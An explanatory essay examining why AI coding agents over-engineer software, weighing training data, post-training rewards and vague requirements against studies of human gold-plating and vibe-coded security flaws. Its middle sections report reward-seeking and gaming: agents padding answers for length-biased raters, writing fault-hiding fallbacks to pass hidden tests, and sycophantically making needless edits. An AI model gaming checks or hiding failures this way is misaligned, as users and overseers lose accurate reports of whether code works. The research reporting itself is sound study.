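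The researchers gave agents a precise specification for the server side of a blogging site, with 19 operations such as publishing an article or adding a comment. Every version had to behave identically and was tested with the same 291 checks, but the required structure varied. At the lowest level, the prompt required only a web framework. Higher levels added some or all of the following: a division of the code into four layers, a particular database, and a particular library for translating between program objects and database tables.

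Performance fell as the demands accumulated. Among the agents that did reasonably well at the lowest level, the share of checks passed dropped by an average of 30 percentage points between the lowest level and the highest. To separate the effects, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single demand:

| Added demand | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| Four-layer structure | −9 points |
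| SQLite database | −14 points |
| PostgreSQL database | −19 points |
| Database translation library | About −1 point |

Results also varied by framework. Averaged over three models, agents passed about half of the checks with Express, Koa and Flask, which are small and leave most things for the programmer to spell out. They passed about a quarter with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on built-in conventions. For example, Django finds certain parts of a program automatically, so the code doesn't always show how they are connected.

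The agents rarely failed by ignoring the required structure. A separate program checked that the layers existed and depended on one another in the right order, and runs that failed this check scored zero. Without this penalty, the average drop would still have been 28 points. About 71% of the analysed failures were logic errors, in which the server started and offered the right operations but gave wrong results.

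This complicates the view more than it refutes it. Code that looks plausible as text can still fail when someone runs it, so a model could learn the look of enterprise software from many fragments and tutorials without learning how the parts fit together. The researchers suggest more training on convention-heavy code as one remedy, which assumes that models have seen too little of it. They also guess that Hono, a small framework, did worst because running it in the experiment took an extra setup step that may be rare in training data.

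The experiment doesn't show what agents prefer, because the prompt always named the framework. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, are also no longer the strongest. For users of such models, though, an unnecessary layer made the software less likely to work.

### How to test the view

The most direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Some developers of downloadable models publish both versions. The earlier version continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so a researcher could give both versions the opening of a project description, such as "Sign-up tool for my running club", followed by a heading for the list of files. Each version would continue the text a few hundred times, with and without the words "for my running club", and the researcher would count the designs with separate services, a database server or a message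 queue.

If the earlier version produces company designs without the phrase and mostly drops them with it, the training text has given it a skewed prior but also the ability to correct it. If the earlier version does this but the later version keeps the company designs despite the phrase, post-training is the more likely cause, perhaps because it rewards answers that look thorough. If both versions keep them, the cause is probably the training text, and most likely what the model learned from it about small projects.

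The comparison would be imperfect because recent training text already includes code by post-trained models, so some effects of post-training could show up in the earlier version too. A more expensive experiment would avoid this by training two small models from scratch on human-written code, one mainly on code from large professional systems and the other mainly on code from personal projects, with the same amount of text and the same languages. If both proposed equally elaborate tools for the running club, the make-up of the training text could hardly be the main cause.

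## The view that training rewards thorough answers

In post-training, developers use ratings or tests to score a model's attempts at many tasks, then adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If extra code raises the score, or never lowers it, the model can learn to over-engineer even if its training text had a fair balance of company and personal projects.

Training could reward thorough answers in three ways. Raters may prefer answers that look more complete. Tests may fail code for a missing check but not for an unnecessary one. Training models to please the user may also make them rarely say that nothing more is needed.

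### Raters who prefer longer answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the longer answer a little more often, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

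*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a finding that longer responses accounted for most of the reward gained in this kind of training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that a model's answers grew rapidly during training unless the researchers penalized length.

Models used as judges can have the same bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, although Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Some penalized padding but still rewarded completeness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names or meaningless extra code could lead judges to accept incorrect programs.

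Even a judge that dislikes padding could reward over-engineering if it prefers complete answers. A sign-up tool with a role system and notifications may look more complete than one without them, and the judge never has to maintain it. But this is a guess, because according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, nobody has directly studied how length bias in training affects code quality.

Developers who look closely at agents' work seem to dislike needless precautions. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that included a fact that made some precaution unnecessary, for example that an automatic system already runs all the tests. Depending on the model, agents took needless precautions in 11.2–58.7% of runs. Twenty experienced developers then rated 800 successful runs. They gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the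 others, and would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of the first group and 78% of the second.

Ratings like these would train a model to do less. However, the researchers had told the developers to consider maintainability and running time, and to mark any unnecessary actions. Someone quickly comparing two long answers may not notice the unnecessary parts.

### Hidden tests and needless checks

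Much of the training for coding agents scores their work with tests instead of ratings. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), for example, a patch scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the agent's copy of the project leaves out the tests that decide its score, so the agent can't look up which cases they cover. Neither scheme scores a patch by its size.

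Suppose an agent in training has written a sign-up tool that works but crashes if someone leaves the name blank. There is a 2% chance that a hidden test tries this, and a four-line check would prevent the crash.

| | Chance of passing | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, penalty of 0.03 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 98% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| With the check | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

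If length isn't penalized, the check is worth adding however long it is. It stops being worth adding once the total penalty exceeds 0.02, which is 0.005 per line for a four-line check.

The effect grows with the number of unlikely cases. If there are 30 of them, each with an independent 2% chance of being in the tests, an agent that ignores them all passes about 55% of the time (0.98 to the power of 30), while one that writes all 30 checks always passes. Training reinforces whatever scores better over thousands of tasks, so the agent can learn to write the checks without doing this calculation.

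Even a tiny penalty would also discourage code that the user needs but the tests don't cover, such as the nightly backup.

Some precautions cannot change the result. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent whose requested test has just passed, and which will succeed whether it submits its work or runs the same test again. They prove that a pass/fail reward teaches the model nothing at such a point, because every option has the same expected reward. Training on tests therefore neither creates nor removes the habit of taking these precautions.

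In experiments with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 97.8% of the runs with needless precautions succeeded, compared with 96.5% of the others. This is mainly evidence about repeated testing rather than surplus code, because at 316 of the 317 points where a successful run first did more than necessary, neither the needless action nor the alternative changed any project files.

Models do add unnecessary checks to code, however. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, many of them to validate or clean up the input. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Of the 530 working repairs with the most unnecessary changes, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks.

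Some defensive code also hides faults. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a forum post, describes a function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the query fails. The program doesn't crash, so it is more likely to pass its tests, but the number is wrong. In the club's tool, the same habit could produce an empty list whenever the database is unavailable, and the run leader would think nobody had signed up. In an October 2025 post that Luo, Zhang and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint, wondering what reinforcement learning was doing to models to leave them "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that can stop a program.

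These observations fit the calculation, but a model could also write the same code by imitating public software libraries, which check their input carefully too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a real training run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and trained copies on invented documents about coding style. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, preferred one style and users preferred another, while other copies learned the reverse.

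Later versions in the training run tended to write code that followed the grader's supposed preference more closely. The published trend averages defensive coding with two minor features, such as the choice of quotation marks. A model like this would write more defensive code if it believed that graders liked such code. But the researchers planted the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't establish what o3 believed without that intervention.

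### When the user keeps asking for more

Language models often go along with what a user seems to want, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy and attribute it partly to training on human approval. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy also makes coding agents keep editing code that needs no more work.

The task was to refactor 60 Java programs, which means to improve their structure without changing what they do. Fifty were short solutions to standard algorithm problems, and ten were highly graded student assignments in object-oriented Java, which divides a program into classes. A language model played the developer and asked for further refactoring in each of ten turns, but was not allowed to specify what to change or why. OpenAI's Codex ran three models and Claude Code ran two, for a total of 3,000 turns.

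The agents left the code alone in only 454 turns (15%). Jiang and colleagues expected a good agent to make at most one round of improvements and then decline to make more. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined after about three turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the GPT models usually continued until the tenth turn or close to it. No model reliably stopped making changes for good.

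The researchers defined six signals of over-compliance. These are the results for the short programs:

| Signal | A low result | The highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed up to the first turn without an edit, relative to the original length | 8.2 times (Sonnet 4.6) | 31 times (GPT-5.4) |
| Lines changed after that turn, relative to the original length | 0 (GPT-5.4, which never stopped) | 6.7 times (Opus 4.8) |
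| Turns with an edit, as a share of turns where the agent stated that none was needed | 4% (GPT-5.5) | 36% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Classes and methods added and later removed, per program | 1.5 (GPT-5.5) | 13 (GPT-5.4) |
| Classes and methods deleted and later restored, per program | 0.02 (both Claude models) | 1.32 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Share of edits to parts already changed in an earlier turn | 3.7% (Opus 4.8) | 23–26% (the GPT models) |

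The figure of 31 is the total number of lines added, deleted or edited over as many as ten turns, divided by the program's original length. A 100-line program would accumulate about 3,100 line changes, but it wouldn't grow to 3,100 lines. On the student assignments, which had 1,395 to 2,065 lines, the ratio was only 0.47 to 0.88.

Most of the measured improvement in quality came in the first turn. After that, the agents kept adding structure with little benefit. Over all ten turns, Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 classes and methods to each short program and removed about seven. On the assignments, GPT-5.5 moved code into new methods or classes 22.6 times per program and merged them back 0.1 times.

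The third signal, which counts turns where the agent says no change is needed but makes an edit anyway, is less reliable than the others. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to find these statements, and when they checked the search's accuracy, they counted a match in a turn with an edit as a false alarm. The signal counts those same turns as contradictions, so the 71.7% it reached for Opus 4.8 on the assignments may not mean that the agent regularly contradicts itself.

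The user asked for every one of these edits, so the experiment shows that models comply under pressure, not that they tend to add things unprompted. Jiang and colleagues call their simulated developer a worst case, and someone who asks for refactoring ten times presumably wants something changed. They also didn't compare models before and after post-training, so the link to training on approval is an inference from earlier research on sycophancy. If the volunteer keeps asking "can you improve it?", the tool may become more elaborate each time.

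Agents can make needless edits in response to a single request too. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports about code that already contained the developers' fixes, so the right response was to leave the program code alone. Depending on the model, the agents changed it anyway in 35–65% of cases, sometimes after recognizing that the bug was fixed.

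Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that this happens because nearly all the tasks in reinforcement learning require a change. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first did not help. Telling them they could leave the code alone raised the share of correct decisions from 65% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. However, it also made them more likely to leave the code alone when an earlier fix was incorrect.

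Some training rewards leaving code unchanged. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the right answer in 13,749 of 65,914 training examples, about a fifth, was to make no edit. However, the Copilot model suggests edits while a programmer types and does not carry out whole tasks.

### Training for smaller changes

Several teams have tried to train the excess away. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair planted bugs. A failed repair scored −0.2. A working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess, which is roughly the share of the function that the model changed beyond the known fix. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failed one (0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2). They compared this with a reward for correctness alone, using kinds of bug that had not appeared in training:

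| Reward | Bugs fixed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Correctness with a penalty for excess | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The penalty cut the excess by about three quarters, and the model fixed slightly more bugs. Its score on a general coding benchmark hardly changed. On real Java bugs, the trained model made edits about a third smaller and fixed almost the same share, though only about 7%.

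Rewarding only correctness may have increased the excess. The untrained model had an average excess of 0.089 in a separate test, but the programs in that test had only one bug each, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Olmo3 7B, to make requested changes to Rust functions. They rewarded it with a score for building and passing tests, multiplied by a score for keeping the edit small. This roughly halved the size of the edits. The share of edits that passed every test rose on code from four other models, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% on code by Qwen3.5, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on code that Olmo3 had written itself.

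The trained model also returned the code unchanged in about 20% of tasks. The reward formula helps explain this. Unchanged code earned about 0.6 if it built, because it still passed the existing tests. A perfect edit as large as the human developer's earned about 0.75. If a failed edit earned nothing, attempting one of that size was worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least 80% (0.6 ÷ 0.75), and this model usually failed.

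Penalties can also have no effect. Luo, Liu and colleagues first rewarded only successful runs with no needless precautions. The training method learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same task, but when the instructions didn't state how much checking to do, all the attempts received the same reward in 71% of cases. After 12 rounds, needless precautions were no less common.

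Training worked better when it compared a necessary action with a needless one at the point where a run first did too much. On tasks that didn't specify how much to check, the share of runs with needless precautions fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time fell from 143 seconds to 90. The success rate fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 93.2%. The training also had to include examples of necessary checks. In an earlier trial without them, the model sometimes skipped checks it had been told to run, and on one set of tasks the share of runs that did everything asked fell from 99% to 70%.

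Some developers of commercial models already penalize length. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2, a model for the code editor Cursor, was trained with rewards for coding style and a penalty that grew with the amount of text and the number of tool calls. Surplus code would slightly reduce the reward under this scheme, because the agent has to write it. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* penalizes long responses during the work, but still scores the final patch by tests alone.

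Training can therefore reduce excess with little or no loss of success, at least in small models and on tasks where researchers know roughly how much work is needed. Zhu, Lim and Kan knew the smallest fix, and Zhong and colleagues had the human developer's edit for comparison. The club's sign-up tool has no such reference, so anyone who wanted training to penalize over-engineering in new projects would first have to decide how much code each project needs.

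### Training rewards or training text?

The two explanations predict different kinds of excess. Tests reward code that prevents failures, such as checks and fallbacks. A message queue doesn't help a sign-up tool pass its tests, and in the experiment by Dente and colleagues, extra layers made failure more likely. Test-based training therefore explains defensive code well but needless architecture poorly. The training text explains needless architecture more naturally. Raters who like complete-looking answers could also encourage it, but there is little evidence that they affect code.

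Differences between models point towards post-training. Rival developers train on much of the same public text but choose their own rewards. In the tests by Zhu, Lim and Kan, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 92% of the bugs with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.4 fixed 77% with an excess of 0.33. A gap this large would be surprising if shared text were the main cause. Newer models also tend to write longer patches, which fits a change in rewards, although the training text changes between models too.

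Zhong and colleagues found that four models with downloadable weights made larger changes to other models' code than to their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. This fits the training-data view better, since a model that had learned an idea of normal code would rewrite whatever departed from it. However, post-training also shapes a model's style, and a fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not follow the pattern.

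Training can remove a habit whatever its origin, so the success of penalties doesn't show that earlier rewards caused over-engineering. Stronger evidence would come from training the same model on new projects with different rewards and counting the unnecessary services and settings in each version's designs. Zhu, Lim and Kan's training run that rewarded only correctness comes closest so far, but its tasks were repairs to functions about ten lines long.

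## The view that missing requirements are the cause, as with human developers

Programmers over-engineered software for decades before language models existed, so the cause may be the situation rather than the models. Anyone who builds for other people without knowing what they need has to guess, and building too much often feels safer than building too little. A freelance programmer who received the running club's one-line request by email might also add a role system in case the club wanted one.

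If this is right, fuller requirements should remove most of an agent's excess without any change to its training.

### Gold-plating before language models

*Software Risk Management* (Boehm, 1991) lists the ten main sources of risk in software projects, based on a survey of several experienced project managers. Gold-plating is fifth, after staffing problems, unrealistic schedules and budgets, building the wrong functions and building the wrong user interface. It was also fifth in Boehm's earlier version of the list, *A Prioritized Top-Ten List of Software Risk Items*, which probably dates from 1988.

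According to Boehm, most of the critical risks come from poorly understanding the field the software is for and from misjudging the job to be done. Boehm also describes programmers who code up neat ideas and expect to adjust them later if they don't suit other people. This usually works for simple things like spreadsheets, but it often leads to disaster in more complex software. An agent that starts building from a one-line request works much like these programmers.

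The distinction between requirements gold-plating and developer gold-plating comes from McConnell's *Classic Mistakes Enumerated* (1996). Missing requirements explain the first kind better than the second. McConnell observes that users tend to care less about complex features than marketing and development staff do, so a specification written without the users will probably include too many of them. But a programmer who adds a feature to try out a new technology may already know that nobody needs it.

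Coman and Ronen (2009) describe how this happens in companies. Marketing staff are under pressure to release a product quickly and may not know the customers' requirements well, so they often deliberately ask the developers for too much.

McConnell's company, Construx, later surveyed 558 software practitioners about 42 common mistakes. The results for four of those mistakes, from Construx's *Software Development's Classic Mistakes 2008* (2010), are below.

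| Mistake | Respondents who said it happened at least half the time | Respondents who said its effects were serious or catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Too little testing and review | 70% | 72% |
| Too little user involvement | 57% | 70% |
| Requirements gold-plating | 44% | 56% |
| Developer gold-plating | 35% | 41% |

Requirements gold-plating was the more common and more harmful kind, which fits this view. The high figure for too little user involvement also fits it, although the survey doesn't show whether the same projects had both problems. The respondents came from Construx's mailing list, blog and forum, and gave impressions rather than counts.

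Users can also cause requirements gold-plating. Construx mentions users who want the "system to end all systems". In such cases, the problem is too many requirements rather than missing ones.

### Why people overvalue their own features

Another possible cause is that people become attached to what they make. Behavioural economists have found three related effects:

- **The endowment effect:** people value a thing more once they own it. The owner of a mug typically wants more money for it than someone else would pay.
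- **The "I designed it myself" effect:** people value a product more if they designed it, because they feel that it originated with them.
- **The IKEA effect:** people value a product more if they put it together, as customers of the furniture company do. The effect fades if they fail to finish.

*Over-Requirement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin, 2012) tested whether people also overvalue software features they have worked on. In the experiment, 212 engineering students read about a planned remote-banking system and rated the importance of 16 features from 1 to 100. Each student then spent 10 or 30 minutes specifying one feature, the same for everyone, and rated it again. The researchers had chosen this feature because it was nice to have but unnecessary. Its average rating rose from 70.77 to 78.11.

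Neither extra time nor extra freedom raised the rating by itself, but the two together did among students who found the task easy. Of those given 30 minutes, students with brief instructions raised their rating by about 20 points, while students with detailed instructions lowered it by about 6. Shmueli and colleagues suggest that a task must be hard enough to create attachment, but not too hard.

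Every student specified the feature, so there was no comparison group. Some of the increase might have come from students rating the feature twice, or from their discovering real advantages while thinking about it.

A later experiment, reported in *The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2016), dealt with part of this problem. The researchers asked 84 students to rank nine features of a banking system, including an unnecessary one, an itemized expense report. The students then took responsibility for a feature, designed its logic and screen, and put the scrambled lines of its code in order. For each task, the researchers assigned a student either the expense report or an essential feature, the display of account balances. Finally, they told the students that management wanted to cut the project and asked them to rank the features again.

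The table gives the change in the expense report's average rank for five of the eight groups, calculated from the published averages.

| Work on the expense report | Students | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Down 0.3 places |
| Responsibility only | 10 | Up 0.2 |
| Ordering the code only | 10 | None |
| Design only | 10 | Up 1.4 |
| All three | 12 | Up 0.4 |

Shmueli and colleagues conclude that all three effects are real. On average, students who had responsibility for the report moved it up by 0.75 places, those who designed it by 0.88 and those who ordered its code by 0.66, all statistically significant rises. However, students who ordered the other feature's code also moved the report up, by 0.57 places, since most of them had worked on the report in another way. Ordering the report's code therefore made a difference of only 0.09 places. The difference was largest for design,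 at about half a place, so the experiment supports the "I designed it myself" effect better than the other two.

People may also plan too many features because they underestimate the work. In *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2013) asked students to estimate how long 16 features of a robot's software would take and choose which to include in a fixed-length project. Some played developers and others consultants, and some knew how long similar features had taken before.

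The more the students underestimated the time, the more unnecessary features they included. Students playing developers included more of these features than students playing consultants. Knowing the earlier times seemed to help but did not eliminate the unnecessary features, so missing information was only part of the problem, even for people.

### Beyond needs, plans and resources

Researchers now distinguish three kinds of excess. Building beyond needs means giving customers more than they require, such as a configurable role system for a club with two kinds of user. Building beyond plans means adding or changing features after everyone has agreed on them, such as adding a photo gallery to the sign-up tool halfway through the project. Building beyond resources means taking on more than the available people, time and money allow, such as three services that one volunteer has no time to update.

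The literature supports missing requirements as one cause of over-engineering among many. Marzi (2022), in *On the Nature, Origins and Outcomes of Over Featuring*, reviewed 59 documents on over-featuring and classed over-engineering as excess beyond needs. Programmers use the word "over-engineering" both for specifying too much at the start and for adding too much during design. The causes Marzi lists include safety margins that developers add because they understand users' needs poorly, attempts to suit every possible user, competition, unclear goals and biases in judgement.

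*Developing Software Beyond Customer Needs and Plans* (Bianchi, Marzi and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed survey, of 307 developers from ten online communities. It doesn't cover excess beyond resources. The developers rated their agreement with statements about their habits and about good practice. Their answers split excess beyond needs into two forms, adding extra features and trying to make one product suit everyone.

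A positive number in the table means that developers with more of a trait approved more of that kind of excess, after allowing for the other traits. A dash means no statistically significant link.

| Trait | Extra features | One product for everyone | Changes to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to their software | 0.39 | 0.31 | – |
| Reliance on past projects | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
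| Intuitive thinking | 0.15 | – | – |
| Rational thinking | – | 0.26 | – |

The link with attachment agrees with the student experiments. The link with past projects is more surprising, because we might expect experienced developers to show more restraint. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that developers rely on earlier projects that only seem similar to the current one. For example, a programmer who has spent years on company software might add a role system to the club's tool out of habit.

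These figures are weak evidence about what developers build. The survey measured approval of extra features rather than the number built. One statement, for example, was that including non-core features is a good way to attract new users. Only about 7.5% of the communities' members responded. The simple correlations between the same traits and extra features are also close to zero (0.02 for attachment and 0.002 for past projects), and the paper does not explain why the numbers in its main analysis are so much larger.

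### Which human causes apply to agents

Pride of authorship has no clear counterpart in an agent. An agent usually starts a new session with no record of having written the existing code, except in the project's files. Zhong and colleagues did find that models changed their own code less than other models' code, but a preference for a familiar style would explain that without any attachment.

The user can become attached to a design, though. A volunteer who spends an evening designing a notification system with an agent may value it more than the other runners do, and ask the agent to keep it.

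Interest in new technology doesn't fit either. The models that Twist and colleagues tested had the opposite habit of choosing what was already popular.

Even so, these human motives could affect agents indirectly, because models learn from software that people wrote, including features added out of pride or curiosity. Bianchi and colleagues cite an estimate by Coman and Ronen that at least 30% of the features in software projects are unnecessary. If that is roughly right, a model could learn to add such features without sharing the motives.

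This weakens the best argument for the missing-requirements view. The long human history of gold-plating is consistent with agents responding to vague requests as people do, but also with agents simply imitating what people built.

Distance from maintenance costs is a more plausible parallel. Boehm measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by the loss it would cause. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a regional federation will adopt the club's tool for thousands of runners, and that rebuilding it for them would take 50 hours. The expected loss from starting small is:

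0.02 × 50 = 1 hour

If separate services and a message queue take the volunteer an hour of upkeep a month, they will have taken 36 hours after three years. Adding them now clearly isn't worth it if a human programmer needs 20 hours to do it. With the same upkeep, the precaution looks worthwhile when an agent might add them in ten minutes.

The answer therefore depends on whose time is counted. Boehm notes that customers, users and maintainers each define a bad outcome differently. A human programmer who hands over the software and leaves can ignore what would be bad for the maintainer, and training that scored only the finished code would not have rewarded an agent for considering it. This remains a conjecture, because none of the experiments with students involved maintaining software.

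People add features to impress colleagues or customers, and an agent may add them because raters preferred complete-looking answers during training. Marzi also lists giving in too readily to customers' requests, which resembles sycophancy. In both cases, though, training rewards explain the agent's behaviour, and fuller requirements would not necessarily change it.

For a model, relying on past projects also means relying on training data, which supplies a default when the request leaves something out, just as a developer's memory of earlier projects does. The student experiment on planning suggests that some kinds of experience help, but those students knew how long earlier features had taken. A model's training data contains a great many designs, but much less information about how long they took to build or whether anyone used them.

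The parallel with human developers is closest when requests are vague. Neither a person nor an agent can tell from the words "sign-up page" how many people will sign up or who will look after the server. But missing requirements don't determine whether an agent builds too much or too little. In *Context Before Code*, vague prompts tended to produce too little. Missing requirements give an agent the opportunity to over-engineer, but something else, such as its training data or rewards, has to lead it to overestimate what the user needs.

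### What fuller requirements would fix

If this view is right, agents should over-engineer mostly where the request leaves requirements open. Suppose the volunteer writes that the club has 40 members and one server and isn't expected to grow, that the tool will hold phone numbers, and that one person will maintain it for an hour a month. The agent would then drop the message queue and the separate services but keep the login and backups. It would also add little unnecessary code when fixing bugs in established projects, where the existing code settles most questions about what is needed.

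Evidence from bug fixes mostly supports this view. Goel and colleagues found no clear sign that agents write much more unneeded program code than human developers do when fixing bugs. Missing requirements are a weaker explanation for needless precautions, because the agents in *ParanoiaEval* often took them even though the task included a fact that made them unnecessary.

One could test this directly by giving human programmers and agents the same two briefs for the club's tool, a one-line request and a full description, and counting the unnecessary parts in each design. If both groups overbuild from the one-line request but not from the full description, missing requirements are probably the main cause. If only the agents still overbuild from the full description, the cause is more likely to be in the models. If neither group overbuilds from the one-line request, the problem may be rarer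 than the complaints suggest.

Even if the view is right about the cause, fuller requirements may not remove the excess, because they may themselves be gold-plated. If the volunteer's description includes a points system, a photo gallery and support for several languages, an agent that follows it will build all three. The student experiments suggest that the volunteer will find these features harder to give up after working out their details.

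Boehm's remedies take this into account. They include requirements scrubbing, which means removing whatever isn't essential from the list, and comparing each feature's cost with its benefit. A team can also build a prototype to find out what people want before committing to the rest, or design to cost by setting the budget first and choosing features that fit. The club could design to cost by allowing one program and an hour of upkeep a month. That limit would rule out a message queue even if the volunteer had never heard of one.

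Requirements also rarely list what to leave out. To infer from "40 members" that a club doesn't need a message queue, you have to know how little traffic 40 people produce. An experienced programmer makes that inference easily, but a model that has learned a wrong idea of what small clubs need may not.

No one can write down every requirement in advance, either. The volunteer may not think to mention that two members share a phone, or that the run leader needs the list in a park with no signal. Writing a complete description could take longer than building the tool, so the agent will have to find some of these facts in the club's files or ask about them.

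## The view that the extra engineering is worth having

The explanations so far rest on the assumption that the extra work is a fault, but many programmers would defend at least some of it. A precaution that looks excessive at first can seem well worth the effort if a disk later fails.

### The case for building more

Small projects sometimes grow, and some things are much harder to add later. Even programmers who accept YAGNI keep lists of exceptions. Luke Plant's *YAGNI exceptions* includes version numbers for file formats and for the interfaces between programs, timestamps, and logs of what a program did, since it is often too late to start logging once someone notices a fault. Simon Willison (2021) endorses the list in *PAGNIs* (short for "probably are gonna need its"). Willison would override YAGNI when adding something later takes so much more work than adding it early that the risk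 of wasted work is worth taking.

Users without training also don't know what to ask for. A volunteer who has never run a website may not think of backups or rules about who can see the phone numbers, while a professional would include both without being asked. Willison also recommends Jacob Kaplan-Moss's list of basic security measures that are easy to add at the start of a project and get harder the longer a programmer puts them off.

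Agents have strengthened the case for extra engineering by making code faster to write. In *Writing code is cheap now* (February 2026), Willison writes that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a day or more, and that many programming habits are based on this. He now suggests prompting an agent even when instinct says that something isn't worth the time. At worst, the developer finds ten minutes later that it wasn't worth the tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Willison doesn't think good code has become effortless, and he still lists simplicity and YAGNI among its marks.

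Some people go further and argue that complexity matters less once agents maintain the code, because the usual advice on keeping code simple was meant for human readers. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes this as a recurring claim and tests it.

### Apps with too little protection

Good evidence, mostly from vibe coding, shows that too little engineering does harm. In vibe coding, a user describes an application and leaves the design and code to an agent, with little review. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a website for building apps by chat, had written at least 90% of the code. They then audited 200 randomly chosen applications that were live on the web.

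Two coding agents, each with two sets of security guidance, searched every application for flaws and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. After an automated check, two researchers examined the remaining candidates in the code and on the live sites. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, counting only those that both judged an attacker could exploit.

Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one flaw, and about two thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The most common kind, found in 64% of applications, let people see or change things they should not have had access to. One login page never checked the password, although the code contained a note to add the check later. If the club's tool had the same flaw, anyone who knew a member's email address could log in and perhaps read 40 people's phone numbers.

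Deng and colleagues trace 63% of the flaws to gaps in knowledge. Most often, neither the user nor the agent recognized what security the application needed. Another 15% came from designs that were good enough for a demonstration and then went live. In one project, the agent followed an instruction in the project's instruction file to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character a few places and is trivial to undo.

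The study has no comparison group of similar applications written by people, so it can't show whether agents are more careless. Some of the builders may also have been experienced programmers. But some apps have already exposed private data. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports that researchers found about 4,000 of 159,041 Lovable apps doing so, with passport scans among the exposed data. That is 2.5%, far below 91%, but it counts only apps that were leaking data, not all apps with an exploitable flaw.

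In one well-known case, the founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote none of its code. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* ("AI is mass-producing apps and laying mines as it goes"; wiwi, 2026), the security company Wiz found that the site's misconfigured database let anyone read and change all its data, including 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

These cases support extra work on basic security checks. Moltbook needed correct database permissions and the login page needed a password check. Extra architecture, such as a message queue, would not have made either safer, and it can make protection harder. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent added an access check to a new group of operations and left 11 older ones open. If the club's tool consists of three services, the agent has to get the same check right in all three.

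The figures by size point both ways:

| Lines of code | Applications | Average flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The larger applications had more flaws in total, though a small application can still be unsafe. The larger ones probably also did more, so the table doesn't prove that surplus code adds flaws, but it also doesn't support the idea that more code means more safety.

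### What happened in 806 projects

The largest study of the drawbacks is *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He, Miller and colleagues (2025). They found 806 public projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, and treated the date each project added the file as the date it adopted Cursor. They compared these with 1,380 projects that never added such a file but had the same main programming language and similar past activity.

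They compared the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an adopter's complexity score rises from 100 to 170 while the score of similar projects rises from 100 to 120. The method attributes only the gap to Cursor:

170 ÷ 120 ≈ 1.42, or about 42% more

This assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. He et al. found no sign of different trends before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible.

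| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | No clear change |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +42% |
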